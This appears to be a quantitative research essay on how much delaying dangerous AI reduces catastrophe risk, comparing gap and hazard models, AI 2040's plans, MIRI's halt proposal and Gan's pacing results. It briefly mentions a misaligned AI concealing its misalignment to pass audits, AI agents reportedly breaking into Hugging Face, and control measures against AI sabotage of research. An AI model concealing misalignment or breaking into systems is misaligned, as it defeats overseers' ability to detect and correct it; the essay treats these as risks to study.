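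*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky said that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right goal is to maximise the log odds of survival. Measuring progress in log odds lets people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe agree about how good a discovery is. If a discovery halves the odds of catastrophe, the risk falls to 98% for someone who had put it at 99%, and to 11% for someone who had put it at 20%.

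However, log odds are a poor guide to where a year does the most good. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of success is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 30%. With s = 5, a year adds 0.42 percentage points to their overall chance of about 3%, and nearly all of that gain comes from the 30% view, which they think is probably wrong. A year adds the same amount to the log odds under both views, so if this person relied on log odds, they would see no reason to prepare especially for the view under which a year can matter.

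### Weighting worlds by how much one can change them

So in general, one should weight each possible world by its probability times the difference one can make there. The overlap integral does this for a small delay, with f_C as the probability and f_A as the difference.

Someone who thinks in terms of risks rather than dates can use p(1 − p) as a proxy for the difference one can make, if s is about the same in every world. The hypothetical person below thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if dangerous AI comes within 5 years, 50% likely if it comes in 5 to 15 years, and 5% likely if it comes later.

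| Arrival of dangerous AI | Probability | Weight by influence | Share of the worlds that go well | Share of the worlds that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 30% | 13% | 3% | 63% |
| 5 to 15 years | 30% | 69% | 28% | 33% |
| After 15 years | 40% | 18% | 70% | 4% |

Some people plan for the typical future in which alignment succeeds, which would mean preparing mostly for dangerous AI that arrives after 15 years, when things nearly always go well without help. Planning for the typical disaster would mean preparing mostly for early arrival, when a year's delay rarely changes the outcome. In the influence column, more than two thirds of the weight is on the middle period.

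The rule changes almost nothing with Lifland's numbers. His risk estimates run only from 65% to 45%, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.23 and 0.25, and each period's weight stays nearly proportional to its probability. The rule matters only for people whose risk estimates vary a lot between worlds.

This reasoning is also easy to abuse by assuming one convenient thing after another, on the grounds that the plan only matters if they are all true. Five independent assumptions with a 30% chance each have about a 0.2% chance of all being true, and any weight given to that case has to include this probability.

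### Do early worlds give more influence?

Many people in AI safety focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon, because few others are preparing for it and the risk is higher. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this focus in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and define "leverage" as a strategy's expected impact within one of these worlds, regardless of how likely that world is.

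Their measure of impact multiplies the value of the future without an AI takeover by the points of takeover risk removed. The gap model leaves out that value. Removing a point of risk is worth less if the future would probably go badly even without a takeover.

They give reasons why longer timelines could make the possible risk reduction either larger or smaller. Longer timelines leave more time for money, researchers and understanding to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. But governments and other institutions would also have had longer to respond, leaving less of the risk for any one group to remove. They conclude that the possible reduction is probably larger on short timelines, at least for people who can start work immediately.

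Each of them estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities: that nobody gains extreme power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that society does not go wrong when reflecting on its values.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
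| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, so the drop after 2035 is somewhat smaller than the printed figure suggests. Concentrating on the 2027 world over the 2035 one makes sense only for someone who can remove about 1.3 times (Taylor) or 1.5 times (MacAskill) as many points of risk there. Both think that experienced researchers and policymakers probably can, and that funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a short time. They think work on takeover has the most leverage if timelines are 2 to 10 years.

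MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough note and say that the same exercise on a different day could have reversed the ranking. Much of the fall after 2035 comes from the assumption that China becomes more likely to gain a decisive lead, which Taylor puts at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three worlds. They argue for those numbers only briefly. Whatever the right numbers are, a weight should include what success is worth as well as how far one can raise its chance.

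Preparing for a delay has an advantage over most other work here, because the legal and technical means to pause AI in 2028 would probably still work in 2035. Preparing them in case AI comes early therefore also helps if it comes later. A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes sooner.

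### Three objections

Anyone who says that a year's delay is worth nothing has to be nearly certain either that alignment will be solved in time without it or that alignment won't be solved in time even with it. Past changes in expert opinion give little support for that much confidence. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever come to understand human values, and many now think that part of the problem is much easier than they feared. Dalrymple's estimate fell by more than 30 points in one revision. If informed people change their minds by this much, few of them should put 99% on either outcome.

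Doubt raises the value of a year's delay only if it shifts probability to the contested worlds, where either alignment or dangerous AI could arrive first. Suppose a pessimist who was sure that alignment is out of reach becomes 10% doubtful. If they move that 10% to "assured", their risk falls to 90% and a year's delay is still worth nothing. If they move it to contested worlds where the gap between the two arrivals has a median of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years, a year's delay lowers their risk by 0.8 percentage points. Someone persuaded by Garriga-Alonso on some days and by Yudkowsky on others is very uncertain, but can still consistently think that a year makes no difference.

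The second objection is that a small probability matters when the stakes are this large. If the chance of success is one in a thousand and s is 5 years, a year adds 0.02 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, and it is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from "almost no difference" that there is "no reason to bother". It is a weaker argument for choosing a year's delay over other ways of reducing the risk, including a much longer halt, because the same stakes multiply their value too. The estimate of 0.02 points also comes from the far tail of a curve, so it depends heavily on the choice of distribution. As Coral replied to Amber, large stakes don't make a ten-point improvement available.

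The third objection is that the three kinds of world are not separate, because a partial solution to alignment can move a world from one kind to another. *Success without dignity* suggests that if aligning human-level AI takes little effort, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help to keep them in check. Hubinger hopes that "control", measures that stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging research, would give people longer to get useful alignment work out of such systems. Leike's plan needs only a trustworthy AI researcher at human level. The AI systems that human researchers build could therefore solve alignment even if the researchers could not.

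Suppose someone puts 60% on alignment being out of reach for human researchers, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that automated research would bring the alignment date close to the capability date. Then 20% of their probability moves to the contested worlds. If the gap between the two dates in those worlds has a standard deviation of 5 years, this adds 1.6 points to the risk that a year's delay removes. But automated research would probably compress both dates into a short period. If the standard deviation is 1 year, it adds 6.8 points, as long as the delay holds back the dangerous systems and leaves the automated researchers running.

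The weak point is that those AI researchers may not be trustworthy. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work. In Leike's informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That shows the tools were already useful, but it doesn't show that they could do the research unsupervised. If shared errors go unnoticed, researchers may believe that alignment has arrived when it has not, and a year's delay that ends because of that belief removes no risk.

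## Longer delays, and delays decided as evidence comes in

Proposals to slow AI range from a few months to several decades, and a delay's value does not grow in proportion to its length. A delay of d years is worth P(0 < G ≤ d), the probability that alignment would otherwise arrive late, but by no more than d years. If the gap G follows a normal distribution, this becomes

value of d years = Φ((d − m)/σ) − Φ(−m/σ)

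where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Plotted against d, the formula gives the *delay curve*.

The slope of the curve at d is the density of the gap at d. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, that density is highest at the median. So if someone expects alignment to be late, each further year of delay is worth more than the one before until the delay reaches the median gap, and less after that.

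The table uses a median gap of 10 years and a spread of 7.07 years, which is the spread when the two dates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 years.

| Length of delay (years) | Value of its last year (points) | Value of the whole delay (points) | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 89.8% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 42.1 | 50.0% |
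| 15 | 4.6 | 68.2 | 24.0% |
| 20 | 2.3 | 84.3 | 7.9% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 91.9 | 0.2% |

Multiplying the first year's value by ten gives 23 points for a ten-year delay, a little over half the true figure. The tenth year is worth more than twice as much as the first because a gap of nine to ten years is much more likely than a gap of less than one year.

Because of this shape, someone with these beliefs should want either no delay or a long one, if every year of delay has the same downside. A delay of about 14.5 years has the highest average value, 4.5 points per year, while a five-year delay averages 3.2. So whenever a five-year delay is worthwhile, a 14.5-year delay is better.

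### Dismissing one year and demanding decades

Now compare three people who share the spread of 7.07 years but expect different gaps.

| Median gap (years) | First year (points) | First ten years (points) | First fifty years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 42.1 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 42.1 | 92.1 |
| 50 | about 0 | about 0 | 50.0 |

The first two people each gain 42 points from a decade's delay, but their yearly gains come in opposite order. For the person who expects a close finish, the first year adds the most and the tenth adds 2.3 points, so a short pause suits them well.

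For someone who expects alignment to be 50 years late, the first decade of delay removes less than a hundred-millionth of the risk. Nobody should be that sure, but early delay still helps much less than later delay when the spread is far wider. With a spread of 20 years, the first year removes 0.09 percentage points of risk, the first decade 1.7 and the fifth decade 19. This person can therefore consistently dismiss a one-year pause and demand a 50-year halt.

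However, believing that alignment is far off does not by itself justify this combination. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 more years of work, with a log-uniform distribution. At the median, alignment arrives 22 years after dangerous AI, yet the first year of delay is worth 1.4 percentage points, the tenth 0.7 and all ten together 10. The probability density for alignment's arrival falls from the start, so the first year of delay is always the most valuable. Anyone who calls a one-year pause useless must therefore believe that early success is nearly impossible, not just that alignment will probably take decades.

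### AI 2040 and its alternatives

The most detailed proposal for a delay of about ten years is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans in every field, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

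On the delay curve with a median gap of 10 years, a ten-year delay would be worth 42 points and leave an even chance of catastrophe. But the first AI able to take control from people may arrive before superintelligence, and its arrival is closer to the capability date. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared several plans by how much time each would leave between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates, all for plans attempted from early 2029.

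| Plan | Years from automated coding to takeover-capable AI | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Points per extra year, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 | 25% | – |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 150 |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 12.5 |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the lead for safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 3.3 to 10 |
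| A: verified international slowdown | 6 | 72% | 5.5 to 7.3 |

The last column is calculated from Lifland's figures. From Plan D to Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 47 percentage points over five extra years, or 9.4 points per year, which is far more than in most of the earlier examples.

Time cannot account for all of the difference between the plans. The period is only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the chance is 15 points higher. The two plans differ mainly in how much the leading company spends on safety. Plan A increases safety resources on a larger scale. By Lifland's estimates, it gives safety researchers 5,000 times as many working years as Plan D and 200,000 times as much computing power. In the gap model, Plan A is much more than a pure delay because it postpones the capability date and also brings the alignment date forward. Lifland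 is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be enough, and in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. If people first built human-level AI researchers that were really aligned, and a billion copies worked at a hundred times human speed, he thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. His median gap therefore depends on first building such aligned researchers, which nobody has done yet. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

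### Greenblatt's lead times

Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already ranked plans by how much time they leave for safety work. In his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides a lead time of ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C one company has a lead of two to nine months over its rivals. In Plan D a small team inside a company works on safety with little support, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

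Hamamoto reports Greenblatt's 2026 estimates for the similar plans in *AI 2040* as about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D. Combining the two sets gives a rough price for time:

- From Plan E to Plan D, the risk falls by 30 points, though neither plan comes with a lead worth mentioning.
- From Plan D to Plan C, it falls by 25 points. If the two to nine months of lead explained all of that, each year would be worth between 33 and 150 points.
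- From Plan C to Plan A, it falls by 13 points over a little more than nine additional years, or about 1.4 points per year.

If Plan B's risk lies between those of Plans A and C, as its place in the ranking suggests, its delay of one to three years lowers risk by at most 13 percentage points more than Plan C's delay of a few months.

By these figures, most of the reduction comes from a company that takes safety seriously and has a few months to spare. That fits Greenblatt's advice that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. The figures also resemble a curve that is steep at first and then flat for a long stretch, as it would be for someone who expects alignment and dangerous AI to arrive at nearly the same time.

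The estimate of 1.4 points per year is fragile, though. Hamamoto also reports individual estimates from *AI 2040* that put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81%, a risk of at least 19%. If one of those estimates is Greenblatt's, Plan A improves on his Plan C by at most about one point, and the nine extra years are worth almost nothing. The definitions of the plans changed between 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of estimates may describe different policies.

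Kokotajlo's figures imply a very different curve. He puts the risk at about 90% under Plan D and 70% under Plan C. If his estimate for Plan A lies in the authors' range of 19 to 30%, slowing down from Plan C to Plan A cuts the risk by 40 to 51 percentage points, or 8 to 10 points for each of the five extra years. He thinks alignment will take more than a few months and probably more than a year. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo support the same ten-year plan, but they disagree about whether most of the risk reduction comes from the first few months or the later years.

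### Halts that end on a condition

MIRI proposes a delay with no fixed length. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume without catastrophic risk. They think reaching that confidence could take decades of dedicated research.

In the gap model, such a halt lasts as long as the gap turns out to be. If it holds, it prevents every catastrophe that late alignment would have caused, but if alignment never arrives, the halt has to last forever. Its value therefore depends on how long governments can keep it up.

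*AI 2040* includes a similar option called Plan S, an indefinite shutdown. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but Hamamoto reports that they expect even a well-run shutdown to "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, notes that the START arms control treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

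Suppose a halt has the same chance of collapsing each year. The model can include this by weighting each possible gap by the probability that the halt lasts that long. The spread is again 7.07 years.

| How long the halt has an even chance of lasting | Value if the median gap is 10 years | Value if the median gap is 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 46 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 years | 79 points | 50 points |

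The people who most need a long halt also lose the most if it is fragile. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggests that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Another wants a shutdown that buys more than 25 years. For someone who puts the median gap between dangerous AI and alignment at 50 years, with a spread of 20, even a 25-year halt that was certain to hold would raise the chance that alignment arrives first by only 10 percentage points.

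A collapse can also undo part of the delay. Kokotajlo points out that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing during an agreement, so developers who broke it might restart with ten or a hundred times the computing power. Plan A therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Plan S has a different weakness. Alignment researchers have less to work with while capabilities are frozen, so they make less progress before a collapse, and each year of shutdown shrinks the gap by less than a year.

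### What it is worth to know before delaying

Each delay considered so far was chosen without knowing how hard alignment is. A reviewer of Plan A on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that the pace of AI development should change as evidence about that difficulty improves. We can quantify such evidence using the contested share, which is the probability that timing can matter at all.

In the earlier case, 35% of worlds are assured, 35% are out of reach and 30% are contested, and the contested gap has a median of zero and a spread of 5 years. A one-year delay in every world removes 2.4 points of risk. If a perfect test showed which kind of world we are in before anyone had to decide, governments could delay only in the contested worlds. They would still remove 2.4 points of risk, but the expected delay would be 0.3 years instead of one.

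They could also use the time they save to delay longer in the contested worlds. A delay of 3.3 years there averages out to one year, the same as the blind policy, and removes 7.4 points.

An even better policy is to halt in the contested worlds until alignment arrives. That would remove all 15 points of risk there. Half of the contested worlds need no delay and the others need four years on average, so the average delay across all worlds would be 0.6 years. This policy requires people to recognise a working solution when they have one.

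If the test shows that alignment is out of reach, that is not a reason to race ahead. A one-year delay would do nothing in that case, but a halt of many decades, or never building the system, might help. Saving 0.7 years is clearly a benefit only if alignment is assured.

Information has value only if it could change a decision. A government that would accept a year's delay to remove at least one point of risk would delay without any test, so a perfect test saves it time but removes no extra risk. A government that requires at least four points would not delay without a test, because a year would be expected to remove only 2.4. After a result of "contested", a year would remove 7.9 points, so it would delay. This second government therefore reduces risk only if it has the test.

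### Noisy signals

No real test would be perfect. The table assumes that a test flags some worlds as contested, sometimes wrongly, and that a government delays by one year whenever it sees a flag.

| Test | Contested worlds flagged | Other worlds flagged | Expected delay (years) | Risk removed (points) | Points per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
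| Good | 80% | 20% | 0.38 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Even with the good test, delaying a year only after a flag removes less risk than delaying a year in every world, because the test misses a fifth of the contested worlds. The test does better when the government uses the time saved to delay longer after each flag. A delay of 2.6 years after each flag averages one year across all worlds and removes 4.8 points of risk, twice as much as delaying a year in every world.

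The weak test may be useless in practice. A year's delay is worth 3.1 points after a flag and 1.8 points without one. The result wouldn't change the decision of a government that delays for any gain of at least one point, or of one that requires at least four.

These examples treat errors as random, but errors in alignment tests probably tend to make AI look safer than it is. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies can't simply fix problems as they appear, as OpenAI would after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He answered that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI might realise it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer has to.

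Suppose AI systems always pass an audit in the worlds where alignment is assured, and pass half the time in all others. A clean result raises the probability of an assured world only from 35% to 52%. The contested share falls from 30% to 22%, and a year's delay is still worth 1.8 points. A government that took the clean result as proof of safety and skipped the delay would lose that value. To rely on an audit, people need to know how often a deceptive system would pass it, which is hard to measure on systems that deceive well.

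### Signals that come too late

Suppose there is a 40% chance that dangerous AI arrives before the perfect test exists. If governments delay only after a positive result, they remove 1.4 points instead of 2.4, with an average delay of 0.18 years. If they also delay by a year whenever the test is not ready in time, they remove the full 2.4 points, with an average delay of 0.58 years. The rule for what to do without a test result accounts for most of the delay and two fifths of the benefit, so it deserves as much thought as the test.

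Even a warning that arrives in time is useless if nobody is able to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to coordinate one. In the model, an off switch that nobody uses removes no risk, but without one, a warning that leaves only a few months to act would come too late.

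This gives a short pause a value that the delay curve leaves out. In *AI 2040*, governments pause new training runs in 2029 while they declare their chips and learn to inspect each other's data centres. Suppose a one-year pause in every world also gives researchers time to find out which kind of world it is, and governments then continue for three more years only in the contested worlds. The delay averages 1.9 years and removes 8.6 points, the same reduction as a four-year delay in every world, which takes more than twice as long. The first year directly removes only 2.4 points, but what researchers learn during it lets governments remove the other 6.3 with much less delay.

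Each year of delay without a solution is also evidence about how hard the problem is. The effect of that evidence on the value of further delay depends on the shape of the belief. With a normal gap that has a median of 10 years and a spread of 7.07, one more year is worth about 2.5 points if dangerous AI is ready and alignment is not. After ten years of delay without success, one more year is worth about 11 points, because the solution is overdue and the remaining possible dates for it are close together. A government with this belief should never abandon a delay because of slow progress.

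With the log-uniform belief and dangerous AI ten years away, the value of one more year falls from 2.1 points at the start of the delay to 1.2 after ten years of failing to solve alignment. A failed decade suggests that the problem belongs to a harder class, so it makes more sense to change the approach than to keep waiting. Some commenters on *AI 2040* already want to use a long shutdown to raise human intelligence first and leave alignment to the people who come after.

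## When safety builds up gradually instead of arriving on a date

Much safety work, such as building a better test or monitoring tool, makes a disaster somewhat less likely whether or not anyone ever finds a complete solution to alignment. In the gap model, though, a year of alignment research is worth nothing unless it completes that solution. To describe gradual progress, we can replace the alignment date with a growing stock of safety knowledge that lowers the *hazard*, the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has escaped it so far.

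### From a monthly hazard to a probability

Adding up the hazard over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. A hazard of 1% a month for a year makes H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is slightly lower than H, because a catastrophe can happen only once. If we cut the period into n short steps, the chance of getting through each step is 1 − H/n, and the chance of getting through all of them approaches e^(−H) as n grows. So

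probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

This gives 11.3% for H = 0.12 and 63% for H = 1. A 75% probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Gan, an economist, measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that a stock of S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Suppose each month of safety research adds a to the stock, and developers stop capability research for d months while safety research continues. The pause adds ad to the stock, which multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−ad). If waiting is itself harmless, the risk becomes

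1 − e^(−H × e^(−ad))

The rate at which this falls at d = 0 is the value of a short pause, per month:

marginal value of delay = aHe^(−H)

The slope of He^(−H) is (1 − H)e^(−H), so the value peaks at H = 1, where the risk is 63%. The value approaches zero when H is tiny, because there is little hazard to remove, and when H is very large, because a month removes a lot of hazard but what remains is still almost certain to be fatal.

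The table uses a = 0.086 per month, the value in Gan's main scenario. At that rate, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

| Risk without a pause | H | Value per month at the start (points) | Value of a 12-month pause (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.0 | 28.1 |
| 63% | 1.00 | 3.2 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 3.0 | 36.1 |
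| 95% | 3.00 | 1.3 | 29.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.06 | 8.5 |

Someone at 99.9% gains almost nothing from the first month but 8.5 points from a year, because each month brings H closer to the range where further progress changes the outcome. A pessimist's delay curve in the gap model has the same shape.

### The same result as a gap

The gap model and the hazard model give the same chance of avoiding catastrophe after every delay d if G follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. That chance is the probability that G is at most d in the gap model, and e^(−H × e^(−ad)) in the hazard model. The matching distribution peaks at ln(H)/a and has a standard deviation of 1.28/a. Its density at zero is aHe^(−H), so the hazard formula for the value of a short delay is a special case of the earlier result that this value is the density of the gap at zero.

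In the gap model, though, the spread comes from not knowing the two dates. Here it remains even for someone who knows H and a exactly, because whether a given hazard leads to a catastrophe depends on chance.

With a = 0.086 and a 75% risk, the matching gap has a median of 8 months and a standard deviation of 15 months. This gap is much smaller than in the earlier examples, so a month's delay here is worth more than a year's delay was to the pessimist in the bell-curve example.

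The rate of safety progress accounts for much of the difference between published estimates. The one point a year in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, corresponds to a = 0.029 per year at his starting risk of 50%. In Gan's scenario, a is about 1.03 per year, or 36 times as high. Neither number is based on a measurement, but some of the gap is plausible because McAleese was writing about ordinary research in 2022, while Gan's scenario begins when AI has fully automated software engineering.

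### Hazard from standing still

The simple formula assumes that nothing can go wrong during a pause. To drop that assumption, we need a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014:

- *State hazard* comes from having AI of a given capability in the world. It builds up with every month spent at that level, because a misaligned system in use has more chances to act against its developers.
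- *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose the steps to the most capable system carry a combined hazard of 0.50, and the systems along the way add 0.02 a month. If development takes 18 months, the total hazard H is 0.86 and the risk is 58%. If it takes 30 months and nobody learns anything useful in the extra year, H is 1.10 and the risk is 67%.

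Learning can outweigh this. Gan weighs the two effects for a short pause, after which development continues along the path it would have followed anyway. Let A be the hazard still ahead, w the state hazard of the current model per month, and m the knowledge that a month of the pause adds. The month removes mA of hazard and adds w, so its value is

e^(−H) × (mA − w)

When there is no exposure during the pause (w = 0) and development is just starting (A = H), the value reduces to aHe^(−H). The value is negative whenever w is larger than mA. With m = 0.086, a month's pause raises the risk if current systems would expose people during that month to more than 8.6% of the danger still ahead.

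In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. At the start, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause lowers the risk by 2.9 percentage points. After month 15.9, a pause raises the risk. At month 17, w is 0.18 and A is 0.66, so a one-month pause would raise the risk from 75% to about 78%. By then the lab already has a very dangerous model, and there is little development left for new knowledge to make safer.

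Slowing down throughout is worth less than pausing at the start, because some of the extra time is spent at dangerous capability levels. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a small, steady slowdown removes 0.083 of cumulative hazard per month of delay, or about 2.1 points. Gan also describes a case in which slowing down always increases the risk. If there is no step hazard, every capability level is equally dangerous, and knowledge grows at a fixed rate, then a longer development period only adds months of exposure.

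### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for a regulator to keep two promises found in recent proposals for pacing AI companies. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The second is a limit on how late any level of capability may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake.

In his scenario the ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, and the longest permitted delay is 12 months. The argument has five steps:

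1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers need to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. With all computing power going to safety, they learn 2.74 times as fast as a lab that spends its usual 5%, and one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. Before rounding, that comes to at least 17.2 months of research.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months available.
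5. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

This is a minimum, since a lab that spends all its computing power on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that keeps both promises. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so copying that path takes an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until development ends.

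The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At 0.69, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a 2% risk. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

The 8% reflects more than a year's delay, because most of the computing power also moves to safety for 30 months. At the assumed productivity, a 12-month pause with the usual safety spending lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, and the full policy lowers it to 2%. More safety research can also help without delaying any capability. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%.

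### Which of the numbers are judgments

Nearly all of these numbers are assumptions, as Gan says. The AI Futures Project supplied the most important ones in a worked example: the 18 months of development, the 75% risk at full speed, the three leading companies and the year a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

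Gan gets the productivity of safety research from that last figure. He treats the system of assessors as a 12-month pause at the start, then finds the rate of learning that would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is 8.3% of later hazard per month. The 35-point reduction from a year's pause is therefore an assumption of the scenario, not a result. If the assessors had lowered the risk only to 60%, the same calculation would give 3.6% a month, and a month's pause at the start would be worth 1.2 points instead of 2.9.

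Gan also assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Some of his results don't depend much on his assumptions. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 fall to 0.50 and 0.59. The bounds are the same whether the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, because he scales the ceiling with the risk.

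A more serious dependence is on whether early lessons apply to later models. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of development, the learn-first policy needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The best time for a pause changes as well. He compares 12-month pauses in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk removed, starting at once (points) | Risk removed, starting in the best month (points) |
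|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

In Gan's model, waiting for better systems to study is worth at most about three points, even when stronger models make researchers three times as productive. In the earlier example with useful and dangerous systems, an immediate pause was worthless because alignment work couldn't begin until the useful systems existed. Gan's model starts when AI already writes the software, and its researchers can begin alignment work at any time. Applying his result to a pause today requires assuming that work on today's models would protect people from much more capable ones.

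### When safety research does nothing

If research produces no protection at all, a slowdown only changes how long people live with each level of capability. Gan proves that, in this case, limiting capability research to a smaller constant share of a lab's computing power always raises the risk if there is any state hazard. In his scenario, a limit of 7.7% stretches development from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 points. Requiring researchers to use 21-month-old AI models raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows development most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. Moving computing power from customers to safety research has no effect on the risk.

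A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything from it. The first systems are fairly harmless, so a year with them adds only 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.20. A pause that starts after month 12.8 adds more hazard than it removes.

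This exception holds only if a fast advance is no more dangerous per unit of capability than a slow one. Many people fear it would be more dangerous, because a stockpile of unused chips would lead to a sudden jump that nobody can control. If they are right, the saving would shrink and could turn into a loss.

### Other dangers while people wait

Delaying AI can also leave people exposed to unrelated dangers that an aligned superintelligence might remove. McAleese built his model around that trade-off. In it, the risk of 0.003% a year from sources such as asteroids and nuclear war matters little. New technologies such as engineered pathogens are a bigger worry, with a combined risk of about 8% this century, which he bases on estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. AI might help people handle these technologies if it comes first, but if it comes last, people have to get through each of them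 without its help and then face AI as well.

He doesn't think this justifies hurrying, because developing AI sooner, before the other technologies arrive, also leaves less time for alignment research. He would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a footnote describes a model by Damon Binder from 2021 that gives a general rule for such cases. Let λ be the yearly hazard from other sources, and q(t) the chance that superintelligence turns out well if developers launch it at time t. The chance of surviving until then and also getting a good launch is

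e^(−λt) × q(t)

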